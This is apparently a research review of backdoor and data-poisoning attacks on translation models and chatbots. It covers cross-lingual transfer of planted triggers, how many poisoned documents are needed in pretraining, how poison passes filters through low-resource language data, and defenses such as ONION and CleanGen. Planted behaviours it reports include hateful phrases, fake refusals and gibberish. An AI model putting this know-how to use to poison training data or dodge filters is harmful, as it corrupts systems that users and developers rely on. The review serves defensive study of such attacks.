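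Filtering by similarity score removed hardly any of the wrong-language pairs, presumably because each was a good translation apart from the planted word. The score measures how closely two sentences match in meaning, regardless of which languages they are in.

These results don't show that Malay–Javanese was easier to poison than a larger language pair. To test that, Wang and colleagues added sentence pairs with inserted words to Indonesian–English data, which they had cut to the size of the Malay–Javanese set. They report that the poison rarely got past the filters, but they show this result only as curves on a graph. They also found that inserting random words could raise the similarity score in low-resource language pairs but not in high-resource ones. This is some of the most direct evidence that filters work less well on smaller languages, but the size of the difference is hard to tell.

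*A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment on a high-resource language pair, German–English. The researchers added altered translation pairs to copies of bilingual news articles from the UN Refugee Agency, then ran the pages through Bitextor, the software behind the ParaCrawl corpus, with a strict setting for its final filter. On average, 35.2% of the poisoned pairs came out as training data, compared with 42.3% of clean pairs placed on the same pages. With 144 poisoned pairs in total, the difference is about ten pairs.

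In German–English, poison survived filtering at 0.83 times the rate of clean text. In Malay–Javanese, the most similar kind of poison, replaced translations, survived at about 1.2 times the rate of clean text under either filter. Comparing the two figures suggests that the smaller pair gave an attacker an advantage by a factor of roughly 1.5. This estimate is very rough because the two teams used different filters and the Malay–Javanese poison benefited from unusually clean sentences. The advantage seems modest mainly because the German–English filters were also not very good at stopping poison.

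### How far the backdoors spread

Wang and colleagues measured the attack success rate by translating 100 Wikipedia sentences containing each trigger and counting how many translations contained the planted word. The table gives the averages for models trained from scratch with 1,024 poisoned pairs. Only the first direction had poison in its training data.

| Direction | Inserted words | Replaced translations | Wrong-language pairs |
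|---|---|---|---|
| Malay to Javanese | 18% | 40% | 27% |
| Indonesian to Javanese | 22% | 34% | 17% |
| Malay to English | 5% | 4% | 16% |
| Malay to Indonesian | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| Indonesian to English | 14% | 13% | 20% |

For Indonesian to English, the rates were almost the same when training started from M2M-100, at 13%, 13% and 17%. So the backdoors worked between one time in eight and one time in five in the high-resource direction, although the team had not poisoned the Indonesian–English data. The team gives no rates for a clean model. A few of the successes with a common planted word like "new" could be chance, but "orphan" and "Dopey Einstein" are unlikely to appear by chance.

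The first two kinds of poison had less effect on Malay to English than on Indonesian to English, even though the poisoned sentences were supposed to be Malay. This is partly because the Malay averages leave out the words for "slingshot" and "religious", two triggers that Indonesian uses and Malay doesn't, and triggers like these spread best. A further test with inserted words used 4,096 poisoned pairs and ten triggers of each type. On Indonesian to English, the success rate was 32% for nouns that differ between Malay and Indonesian, 19% for nouns that they share, and only 0.3% for backdoors that expanded a number, such as turning 4 into 4,000.

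Wang and colleagues think this is because a shared word appears in more clean pairs, which teach the model the right translation. Xu and colleagues had found something similar in a much smaller German–English corpus of about 200,000 pairs. When they added 16 correct examples of a trigger, an attacker needed about twice as much poison to reach an 80% success rate.

Poisoning barely changed ordinary translation quality as measured by BLEU, the usual metric, which compares a system's output with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. On Indonesian to English, the clean model trained from scratch scored 33.7, and the poisoned ones scored between 33.6 and 33.9. The exception was Malay to Javanese, where wrong-language pairs lowered the score from 16.0 to 11.2. A developer who checked that direction would probably notice the drop, but the average over all directions stayed at 20.6.

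The team also had native speakers rate 50 translations from English into Malay and 50 into Indonesian. The poisoned model's accuracy scores were 0.1 and 0.3 points lower, respectively, on a ten-point scale. The test was small and covered translation directions in which the triggers would rarely appear.

### Checking the headline figures

Wang and colleagues report in their abstract that injecting "less than 0.01%" poisoned data into a low-resource language pair gives an average attack success rate of 20% on high-resource pairs.

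The paper is unclear about whether the 1,024 poisoned pairs were for all eight backdoors together or for each one. It also matters what the poison is a share of. The team used temperature sampling with $T = 1.5$, so Malay–Javanese made up about 1.4% of what the model saw in training instead of its natural 0.4%. These are the possible answers:

| Poison as a share of | 1,024 pairs in total | 1,024 for each backdoor |
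|---|---|---|
| All clean pairs | 0.001% | 0.008% |
| Malay–Javanese pairs | 0.24% | 1.9% |
| What the model sees in training | 0.003% | 0.03% |

"Less than 0.01%" is therefore correct as a share of the whole corpus on either reading, but not as a share of the Malay–Javanese data, which the wording suggests. The poison was at least 24 times as concentrated there.

The 20% success rate matches the result for wrong-language pairs in a model trained from scratch, and language identification (LID) removes about half of those pairs. They are also a poor test of cross-lingual transfer, because the altered text was itself in Indonesian and English, the same two languages in which the model later produced the bad translation. The attack exploited a wrong label, much as an English web page might avoid English filters by ending up in a small language's corpus. Poison that actually used the Malay–Javanese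 data succeeded 13% to 14% of the time on Indonesian-to-English translation, which is the better figure for judging transfer.

The filter test was also separate from the training runs, so the reported success rates come from models trained on all the poison, including the part that the filters would have removed. When the team increased the amount of poison, success rose in the poisoned direction but stayed roughly level on Indonesian to English. Removing a quarter of the inserted-word pairs with LID would therefore probably make little difference to the English results.

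Sampling a small language more often can make a backdoor stronger in that language without making it spread further. In the main test, the model saw each Malay–Javanese sentence pair about five times as often as each Indonesian–English one. Wang and colleagues also tried sampling all language pairs equally often, which gives the small ones much more weight. Of the sampling methods they compared, this had the highest attack success rate on Malay to Javanese and the lowest on Indonesian to English.

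### Shared words and shared script

The explanation that Wang and colleagues offer starts with vocabulary. Their models split text in all six languages into pieces from one common list of 256,000, so *pentas* looks the same to the model whether the sentence is Malay or Indonesian. To translate it, the model also uses the surrounding words and a tag that marks the language. The team writes the probability of a translation $t$ as

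$$p(t \mid s, c, l)$$

where $s$ is the source word, $c$ the context and $l$ the language tag. If enough poisoned pairs link $s$ to the planted word regardless of context, the model may learn to rely on $s$ and pay less attention to $c$ and $l$. The planted translation then appears in other languages that use the same word.

If this is right, a trigger in a different script should not spread in the same way. Tamil is the only one of the six languages not written in Latin letters, so the team tested this by putting ten backdoors that used inserted words into the Tamil–Javanese data. The success rate was close to 90% for Tamil to Javanese and about 62% for both Tamil to English and Tamil to Indonesian. It was low for English to Javanese and Javanese to Indonesian, and zero for English to Indonesian.

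The zero is not very surprising, because an English sentence about Albert Einstein doesn't contain his name in Tamil letters, so nothing in it could set off the backdoor. The result does show that the model had tied the planted phrase to a particular string of letters rather than to Einstein himself. The number 62, one of the ten triggers, looks the same in English and Tamil text, but it didn't work from English to Indonesian either. That fits the poor results for numbers in the Malay tests.

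The 62% rate for Tamil to English is far higher than any rate for English output in the Malay tests, probably because Tamil appears in only 3.62 million of the 98.78 million pairs, which leaves few correct examples of each trigger. People who use such a system to read Tamil news in English would often see the planted phrases, but people who type only English would never trigger them.

### Poisoning the larger pair directly

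An attacker targeting Indonesian-to-English translation could also poison the Indonesian–English data directly. Wang and colleagues don't report training a model this way, so their experiment can't show which route works better. Xu and colleagues did directly poison a language pair with a large dataset. They retrained a competition-winning German–English system on 29.6 million sentence pairs, with a backdoor that turned "immigrant" into "illegal immigrant".

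| Poisoned pairs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 512 | 0.9% |
| 1,024 | 15.6% |
| 2,048 | 53.0% |
| 4,096 | 87.3% |
| 8,192 | 96.4% |

With 1,024 pairs, the direct attack did about as well as the indirect one through Malay–Javanese. With 4,096 pairs, the direct attack succeeded 87% of the time, while the indirect attack averaged 13.5% on Indonesian-to-English translation. The languages, triggers and models differed, so the exact gap means little, but the direct attack kept improving with more poison and the indirect one did not.

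Malay–Javanese poison's better odds of passing the filters wouldn't make up for its lower success rate. If only 35% of planted German–English pairs survive, an attacker has to plant about 11,700 to get 4,096 into the data. That is a lot more work, but it leads to a high success rate that no amount of Malay–Javanese poison reached in these tests. The indirect route makes more sense for an attacker who expects people to check the German–English data closely, which is roughly what Wang and colleagues argue.

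### What carries over to today's language models

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Malay–Javanese is not a very low-resource pair. They used it to simulate one because training data for truly rare pairs is hard to get. Their models were also small and covered six languages, while large translation systems cover hundreds. The models used an encoder–decoder design, in which one part processes the sentence and another generates the translation, whereas most chatbots have only the second part.

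The filter results are the hardest to apply to chatbots, because a similarity score compares a sentence with its translation, and an ordinary web page has no translation to compare. One out-of-place word would also change the LID score of a whole page much less than that of a short sentence. The word would be just as easy to miss on an English page, so this doesn't by itself make a small language more attractive to an attacker. The experiment also left out deduplication and the quality rules that web pages go through. The finding most likely to hold for web text is that well-written poison ranks high in a corpus full of junk.

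The transfer results are more relevant, since chatbots also use one vocabulary and one set of parameters for many languages. A brand name or a politician's name often has the same spelling in Javanese, Indonesian and English, so it could carry a backdoor between them as *pentas* did. But the name would also appear in many clean English pages, which should weaken the effect. The zero for English to Indonesian provides only limited reassurance, because a large model may connect a name in Tamil script with the same name in English much better than these small systems could.

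Fine-tuning might also remove a backdoor. When Xu and colleagues pretrained a translation model on poisoned data and then fine-tuned it on clean data, the attack's average success rate was at most 3%. However, they fine-tuned on 361,000 sentence pairs and pretrained on only 197,000. Fine-tuning is a tiny fraction of a chatbot's training, so it may leave more of the backdoor in place.

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the Malay–Javanese experiment. Later studies, such as *Char-mander Use mBackdoor! A Study of Cross-lingual Backdoor Attacks in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), test general-purpose language models instead, and their results conflict. *TuBA* reports strong transfer between languages, while *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* found none in its test.

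*Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest thing to a tested defense, though it predates the attack. The method matches words and phrases across each sentence pair, then uses a language model to check whether the sentence would read more naturally without a suspicious phrase or with a more usual translation. If so, it discards the pairs that contain that phrase. In German–English data, this cut the success rate of one single-word insertion attack from 89% to 20%. It was much less effective against word replacement, where the rate fell only from 58% to 41%, because a sentence with a wrong word can still be fluent.

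The team tested this defense only on German–English and Czech–English. They warned that it needs a good language model for the language of the translations, and that low-resource languages may not have one. In the 2024 attack, that language would have been Javanese. Language models have improved a great deal since 2022, and one that handles Javanese well could probably check 430,000 short sentence pairs at little cost. It might easily flag the word "snowfall" in the middle of a Javanese sentence, though the many scraps of English software menus in the corpus would also cause a lot of false alarms.

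## Fine-tuning experiments on backdoors that cross languages

The fine-tuning experiments do not test the filters, because the researchers added poison directly to the example requests and answers they trained the models on. The backdoors' success rates in languages the researchers had not poisoned ranged from 0% to over 99%.

### Poisoning one or two languages out of twelve

*TuBA* reports the largest set of these experiments. Most of them used BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned it on 60,000 examples, 5,000 in each of 12 European and Asian languages. They poisoned 1,000 examples in one language, which is 20% of that language's examples and 1.7% of the whole set.

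In each poisoned example, the request ended with a short, harmless sentence that served as the trigger. The answer was one an attacker might want: a fixed hateful phrase, a refusal with a made-up excuse, or a response that opened with the name of a defunct airline. To test other languages, the team translated the trigger. If they had poisoned Chinese, for example, they tested French by adding the French version of the trigger to a French request. The model had never seen that version in a poisoned example. This is a harder test of transfer than the Malay–Javanese translation experiment, where many triggers had the same spelling in Malay and Indonesian.

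The hateful phrase appeared more than 99% of the time in the poisoned language. Transfer from a single language was less consistent. Poisoning Chinese raised the rate above 50% in English and Vietnamese. For refusals written in English, poisoning any one of Spanish, Portuguese, Indonesian, Vietnamese or Chinese gave a success rate above 40% on English requests.

Poisoning two languages at once worked much better than poisoning one. With Portuguese and Vietnamese poisoned, the hateful phrase appeared in 71.3% of tests on average, and in more than 98% of tests in English, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. The average seems to include the two poisoned languages, and without them it would be about 66%.

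The fullest results are for Spanish and Indonesian. The table gives the success rates in the ten languages that the team had not poisoned.

| Test language | Hateful phrase | Refusal in English | Refusal in the test language | Airline name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0% | 99.8% | 88.8% | 99.8% |
| French | 98.7% | 99.2% | 65.5% | 99.8% |
| Portuguese | 96.3% | 99.8% | 86.7% | 99.8% |
| Vietnamese | 99.8% | 99.2% | 88.7% | 99.2% |
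| Chinese | 92.3% | 99.8% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Russian | 46.8% | 82.3% | 32.0% | 2.0% |
| German | 0.0% | 60.2% | 21.5% | 1.7% |
| Japanese | 8.0% | 34.3% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Thai | 0.5% | 14.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Korean | 2.0% | 7.8% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

The team attributes the weak results in the last five rows to those languages being absent from BLOOM's pretraining data. Refusals in English spread most widely, probably because the model could give much the same English answer whatever the language of the request.

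The team then fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to refuse requests in the user's own language. This time the training set contained only one language, so no clean examples in other languages could counteract the poison. The poisoned share was 20%, about twelve times as high as for BLOOM.

With GPT-4o, poisoning the French and Chinese data gave average attack success rates of 99.5% and 99.7% over the 12 languages. (The rates listed for individual languages imply slightly lower averages, but still about 99%.) On English requests, the rates were 99.0% and 97.7%. On the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack worked nearly as well with some languages and very badly with others. When the team poisoned the Thai data, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the planted refusals in other languages only 3.7% of the time, compared with 95.0% for GPT-4o.

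A further test covered 26 languages, including Yoruba. The attack succeeded more than 98% of the time in all of them except Yoruba, where the rate was 95.7% with French poison and 88.7% with Chinese. The team had not poisoned any Yoruba text. The requests were in the poisoned language, French or Chinese, and asked for an answer in Yoruba. So the test shows that GPT-4o can give a planted refusal in Yoruba, but not that poison written in Yoruba would affect English.

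### Spanish poison reached English and Hindi poison did not

Beniwal, Panda and colleagues (2025) used a narrower task in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!* They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse) to rate the toxicity of sentences on a four-level scale. The training set had 24,000 sentences in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Hindi. They poisoned one language at a time by adding a trigger word to 600, 800 or 1,000 neutral sentences and labeling them toxic. The attack succeeds if the trained model rates other neutral sentences as toxic when they contain the trigger.

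One of the 13 triggers was "cf", a rare string with no meaning. In a preprint, Beniwal and colleagues report that this trigger, with 800 poisoned sentences (3.3% of the training set), had average success rates of 71.6% for Gemma, 18.4% for Llama and 13.5% for Aya. They describe these rates as cross-lingual transfer, but the averages include the poisoned language itself. Without that language, the averages fall to about 66%, 11% and 1%.

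The published version replaces these with 66.8%, 54.3% and 41.4%, based on all 13 triggers. Each new figure matches the sum of three averages, one for each family of poisoned languages, when it should presumably be their mean. The means are about 22%, 18% and 14%, and they include the poisoned language itself. A backdoor that worked perfectly in one of six languages and never in the other five would average 16.7%, so the overall averages for Llama and Aya are about what one would expect with little or no transfer.

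The averages also hide large differences between languages. The next table shows how often Gemma rated neutral English sentences containing "cf" as toxic, by poisoned language and amount of poisoning. The last column gives the success rate in the poisoned language itself.

| Poisoned language | English, 2.5% poison | English, 3.3% poison | English, 4.2% poison | Same language, 3.3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
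| Spanish | 49.4% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Italian | 97.0% | 97.8% | 5.4% | 99.4% |
| Portuguese | 94.8% | 86.2% | 31.2% | 100% |
| German | 1.2% | 46.8% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Hindi | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 86.6% |

Hindi poison worked well in Hindi but rarely in English, where its highest success rate with this trigger was 8.4%, in Llama. By contrast, English poison at a 3.3% poisoning rate worked on 92.6% of the Hindi sentences in Gemma. Results for English poison therefore can't show how well poison in a smaller language would transfer to other languages.

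The Spanish row shows the risk of relying on any single figure here. Success in English went from 49% to 99% and then to zero as the amount of poison rose, which looks more like instability between training runs than an effect of the poison. The team tried several training settings, including learning rates that differed by a factor of ten, and the tables don't show which settings produced which model.

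Some of the high attack success rates also come from models that could no longer classify ordinary sentences. When the team poisoned 4.2% of Gemma's training set using *schuhe*, the German word for shoes, in Italian sentences, the attack succeeded 74% to 82% of the time in every language. But the model's accuracy on ordinary sentences was only 24% to 29%, about what guessing among four labels would achieve, so it didn't have a hidden backdoor.

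### A null result in smaller models

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports an attempt to reproduce *TuBA* on two Llama models and one Qwen model, each with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The training set had 2,000 examples each in English, Chinese and French. The researchers altered 200 of the English or Chinese answers to mention McDonald's, either by inserting the phrase at random or by having GPT-5.1 rewrite the answer around it. Transfer to the other two languages was 0% in all 24 combinations of poisoned language, poisoning method, model and test language.

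However, the planted behavior rarely appeared in English. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, English poison worked on only 0.7% to 1.0% of English test prompts, or two or three out of 300. Even if a backdoor this weak transferred fully to French, a test on 300 French prompts could easily find no cases.

The Chinese half of the experiment is more informative because the backdoor succeeded far more often in Chinese than in English, yet the phrase still never appeared in English or French answers. This is evidence against transfer between languages in small models, though it rests on six conditions that measured English.

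The review also describes no trigger for this test. If there was none, the experiment measured how often a model mentions a brand in general, rather than a backdoor. A model that copied its training data perfectly would then mention McDonald's in only about 10% of its answers in the poisoned language. Elsewhere in the same review, a test without a trigger got a brand name into 4% to 7.4% of answers with 10% poison. Another attack, which used a topic as its trigger, succeeded 64% to 72% of the time with 1% poison. The set-up and the size of the models therefore probably explain part of the difference from *TuBA*'s results.

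### Has anyone tested a low-resource language?

None of these experiments tested whether a backdoor planted in a truly low-resource language carries over to English. Hindi, Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian have less text online than Spanish, but far more than Dagbani or Yoruba. Both *TuBA* and *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!* leave lower-resource languages to future work, and no newer experiment seems to have filled the gap. The closest backdoor test is still the translation experiment with Malay–Javanese data.

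*Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (Poppi, Yong and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest fine-tuning result, though it doesn't involve a backdoor. The researchers took two chatbot models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that normally refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned each on 100 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, all in one language. They tried nine languages, including Bengali and Tagalog, which have less text available than most of the others. Whichever language they used, the models then gave harmful answers much more often in the other languages too, including English. The models could still answer ordinary knowledge questions in many languages.

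This shows that training in a relatively small language can change a model's behavior in English. But the change was general rather than tied to a trigger, and every example in the fine-tuning set was harmful. It is also probably easier to remove a behavior that a model already has in every language than to add a new one that appears only in response to a trigger.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training three families of models on ordinary examples in nine languages. In some settings, the models then complied with harmful requests four times as often, though the effect varied a lot with the model, the training language and the test language. So if a model becomes less safe in English after training on harmful Bengali data, that doesn't prove the harmful content carried over. To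 show that, researchers would need to compare the result with the effect of training on the same amount of harmless Bengali data.

### Why the results differ

The usual explanation for transfer is that a multilingual model represents the same request in much the same way across languages, so a change learned in one language also applies in others. *TuBA* plotted the model's internal state at the end of each test prompt. Prompts in unpoisoned languages that set off the backdoor lay closer to the poisoned examples than those that did not. This correlation fits the explanation but does not prove it.

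*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* provides causal evidence of such shared structure in separate models that had each learned a single language. The researchers rotated an English model's internal state to fit a German model's coordinates, then inserted it into the German model. This changed the German model's answer to a factual question in 85% of cases. So some of the shared structure seems to come from the languages and the world they describe, and doesn't depend on training one model on both.

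Poppi and colleagues looked for shared parameters directly. They scored each parameter $\theta_i$ by multiplying how far the harmful fine-tuning had moved it by how strongly the model's error $\mathcal{L}$ on harmful examples depended on it:

$$\text{importance}_i = \left|\left(\theta_i^{\text{tuned}} - \theta_i^{\text{original}}\right)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

When the researchers copied only the top-scoring 20% of parameters into the original model, that model answered harmful English requests about as often as the fully fine-tuned model. They conclude that models store safety behavior in parameters that many languages share. But a fifth of a 7-billion-parameter model is 1.4 billion parameters, so this doesn't narrow the location much.

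Shared structure doesn't guarantee that everything a model learns will transfer. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) tracked how consistently a model answered the same factual questions in different languages during pretraining. For languages with the same script, the consistency score reached about 0.75 to 0.80 after 2 billion tokens and then hardly changed. For languages with different scripts, it improved by only 0.04 to 0.07 over training, even though the model's internal representations of the languages kept growing more alike. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that consistency depends strongly on how well a model can translate the names in a question and its answer. If planted behaviors work the same way, a false claim about a named person may transfer less easily than a refusal. The BLOOM results point in this direction, since on Russian requests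 the English refusal appeared 82% of the time and the airline name only 2%.

The amount of pretraining text in each language also seems to matter. In the BLOOM table, the hateful phrase appeared more than 90% of the time in each of the five languages that BLOOM had trained on and less than 50% in the other five. But the team's explanation is incomplete, because poison in Russian or Japanese also spread to some other languages more than half the time, although BLOOM had supposedly never trained on either. BLOOM might have learned a little of both from stray text in its corpus.

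The amount of pretraining text in a language may matter more when that language contains the poison than when the poison spreads to it. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, poison in other languages worked on 66% of Thai requests, while Thai poison worked on 3.7% of requests in other languages. Gemma's results for Hindi follow the same pattern. This is a problem for an attacker who wants to exploit weak filters, because the languages with the worst filters are mostly the ones that models handle least well. The 95% success rate of Thai poison in GPT-4o suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve, but Thai has more text than most languages in FineWeb2.

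A change of script can stop a backdoor if its trigger is a particular string of letters, as the Tamil results in the translation experiment suggested. In Gemma, English poison worked on 92.6% of Hindi sentences when the trigger "cf" was in Latin letters, but on only 0.4% when it was in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. Transfer into Hindi from the other four languages also fell below 1%. Beniwal and colleagues conclude from the nearly unchanged overall averages that script makes little difference, but they changed the trigger's script only in the Hindi tests, which are a small part of each average.

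The paper also doesn't make clear how the team spelled the trigger in the poisoned Hindi training sentences. If they used Devanagari, the model learned a different trigger from the Latin-letter "cf" in the English sentences, which would partly explain the 0.4% for Hindi poison in English.

Script mattered much less in *TuBA*, where the triggers were translated sentences. Poisoning the Spanish and Indonesian training data led to the hateful phrase in 92% of tests in Chinese and none in German, even though German uses the same alphabet as Spanish and Indonesian.

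In BLOOM, three of the four attacks had average success rates above 95% when the trigger sentence stayed in English for every language, but only 58% to 75% when it was translated. An attacker can't count on users typing an English sentence in the middle of a Korean request, though using a brand name as the trigger would avoid that problem.

A topic can also trigger a backdoor. In one test, the trigger was any request about sports, and the hateful phrase appeared in 91% of English tests, 78% of German tests and 98.5% of Japanese tests. With the translated sentence as the trigger, the rates were 0% in German and 8% in Japanese. The topic trigger produced the phrase in only 9% of Indonesian tests, even though Indonesian was one of the two poisoned languages. It was no better than the translated sentence at producing refusals in Japanese or Korean. In GPT-4o, a more capable model, backdoors triggered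 by sports or by Barack Obama's name worked almost perfectly in every language tested, including those that write his name in another script.

More capable models were often more vulnerable. The difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o is the clearest example, because the team used the same data and method for both. In the BLOOM family, the largest model's average success rate for refusals in the test language was almost twice that of the smallest, which has 560 million parameters. These averages include the two poisoned languages. If both models learned the backdoor equally well in those two, the rate in the other ten languages was about 49% in the large model and perhaps 15% in the small one.

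This pattern has exceptions, so a model's general ability is a poor guide to how readily backdoors in it will transfer between languages. Llama 3 beats Gemma on many standard benchmarks, but *TuBA* found much less transfer in Llama 3. Scoring explains part of the gap, because the tests counted only English outputs and Llama 3 tended to produce the hateful phrase or refusal in the user's language. Llama 3 still showed less transfer than Gemma after the team corrected for this. Aya Expanse, a model built specifically for many languages, showed almost no transfer in the toxicity task.

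Results conflict on whether more poison makes the attack succeed more often. In BLOOM, the success rate rose with the amount of poison and leveled off when 20% of the examples in each poisoned language were poisoned. Even at 5%, or 0.8% of all training examples, the average success rate was above 65% for English refusals and above 40% for the hateful phrase. In Gemma, the average success rate in unpoisoned languages with the trigger "cf" was about 58% with 2.5% poison, 66% with 3.3% and 14% with 4.2%. The BLOOM pattern is more plausible because the Gemma figures vary so much from one model to the next.

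No single factor explains all of these results. The best-supported explanation is that a backdoor transfers between languages only if the model is proficient in both and responds to the trigger in both. A weak model probably isn't proficient enough in a low-resource language. It is unknown whether today's best models are, because the strongest model in these experiments, GPT-4o, dates from 2024.

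### When the language itself is the trigger

An attacker may also want a backdoor that stays within one language. *BadLingual* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models to give insulting or wrong answers whenever the user wrote in a chosen language, and normal answers otherwise. On the task used in training, the attack worked more than 90% of the time in 15 languages, usually with 5% of the training data poisoned. On six tasks taken together, the rate was only 37.6%, and a more elaborate method raised it by up to 37 percentage points. The attack assumes a malicious developer who controls the whole training process, so these results are much less relevant to poisoning through planted web pages.

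### Defenses tested on backdoored models

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoors in BLOOM. On an English benchmark of logical inference, the clean model scored 53.1%, and the four backdoored models scored between 53.5% and 54.1%. Poisoning was easier to notice in the toxicity task, but only when the model was tested in the poisoned language. With 4.2% poison in Spanish, Aya's accuracy on clean Spanish sentences fell from 79% to 56%, while its accuracy in English did not fall.

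The *TuBA* team tried four defenses on the BLOOM models with Spanish and Indonesian poison:

- ONION deletes words from the user's prompt that look out of place to a second language model.
- Clean fine-tuning trains the backdoored model further on 6,000 harmless examples, 500 in each language.
- BEEAR searches for internal states that produce unwanted behavior and trains the model to respond normally in those states.
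- CleanGen compares the answer with the predictions of a clean reference model as the backdoored model writes it, and replaces words that the reference model finds much less likely.

The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded, on average over the languages tested and in English alone.

| Defense | Hateful phrase, average | Hateful phrase, English | English refusal, average | English refusal, English |
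|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 95.0% | 74.7% | 99.8% |
| ONION | 51.9% | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.8% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 53.9% | 74.8% | 71.4% | 93.5% |
| BEEAR | 54.7% | 77.8% | 53.0% | 84.3% |
| CleanGen | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 10.3% |

Only CleanGen came close to stopping the attacks, and it needs a reference model without a backdoor. The team used a second BLOOM model trained on clean data, which a developer with poisoned data would not normally have. When the team used a reference model with a different backdoor, CleanGen removed the original behavior, but the reference model's backdoor appeared in its place 55% to 61% of the time. An older model from a trusted source might be good enough.

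ONION worked better in English and French than in most other languages. Against the attack that inserted the airline's name, it cut the success rate from 99.8% to 36% in English, but only from 99.2% to 86.8% in Vietnamese. English users would therefore get more protection than the averages suggest.

OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4o's parameters, so the team could not apply the defenses that need access to them. With ONION, the attack's average success rate was still 89.3% for French poison and 82.9% for Chinese. Rewording the trigger in four ways left the rate above 95%, so the model had apparently learned something closer to the trigger's meaning than its exact words. A developer who blocked only the exact trigger sentence would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

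Further safety training is also an unreliable remedy. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that, for a different, English-only backdoor, training on 50 refusals of harmful requests cut the backdoor's success rate from 56% to 6% in a Qwen chatbot model but raised it from 82% to 88% in a Llama one.

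## Pretraining experiments: how many poisoned documents are needed

In the fine-tuning experiments, poison usually made up between 1% and 20% of a small training set. A planted web page is a far smaller share of pretraining data, so several teams have trained models from scratch to find out how much poison is needed to have any effect. None of them wrote the poison in a low-resource language, so their results apply to such languages only by inference.

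### Early experiments with a fixed percentage

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison in pretraining data still affects a finished chatbot. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then gave each model clean safety training, first on examples of helpful and harmless answers and then on pairs of answers where the model learns to favor the better one. They planted four behaviors, each in separate models:

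- writing gibberish when the trigger appears;
- repeating a private prompt when the trigger appears;
- obeying harmful requests when the trigger appears;
- favoring one product over another, or getting a particular fact wrong, with no trigger at all.

Every attack except the third survived the safety training. Models poisoned with the third attack gave unsafe answers about as often as clean models, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. The gibberish attack was the most durable. It survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, and at higher rates some models answered with gibberish every time the trigger appeared.

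Zhang and colleagues didn't test filters, but they discuss which of their poisoned documents a filter might catch. They expected the examples that teach a model to repeat prompts or prefer certain products to pass most filters, because these are in ordinary English and contain none of the leftover web code that filters look for. They thought toxicity filters might detect some of the harmful answers, and filters for improbable text might detect the gibberish. If so, gibberish output, the most durable behavior, is also one of the easiest to filter out in English. It might be harder to filter out in a low-resource language, because a filter for improbable text needs a model of probable text in that language.

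If poisoning required a fixed percentage of the training data, large models would be hard to poison. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 15 billion tokens, which is more than most attackers could get into a corpus.

### Why 250 documents were enough

Souly and colleagues tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and twice as much. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

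The planted behavior was again gibberish after a trigger. The team measured it by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text was noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

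The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but it was no harder to poison.

The results from 2024 fit this fairly well when converted into tokens. For Zhang and colleagues, 0.001% was about a million tokens, which worked, while 0.0001% was about 100,000, which did not clearly work. Souly and colleagues' threshold lies between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens. (The comparison is rough, because the earlier team measured the effect after safety training.)

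### Switching from English to German

In their second pretraining experiment, Souly and colleagues used the backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from saved copies. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Runs with the same number of poisoned samples had similar success rates, even though some included far more clean text.

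The backdoor probably needed far more than 250 poisoned documents. In one test, the team used batches made up entirely of poison, each containing the 1,024 samples the model learns from in one step. The backdoor worked reliably after about four of these batches, or roughly 4,100 samples. Poison packed this densely is less efficient than poison spread through the data, so fewer than 4,100 might be enough. But the 250-document result is for a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, which may be one of the easiest behaviors to plant.

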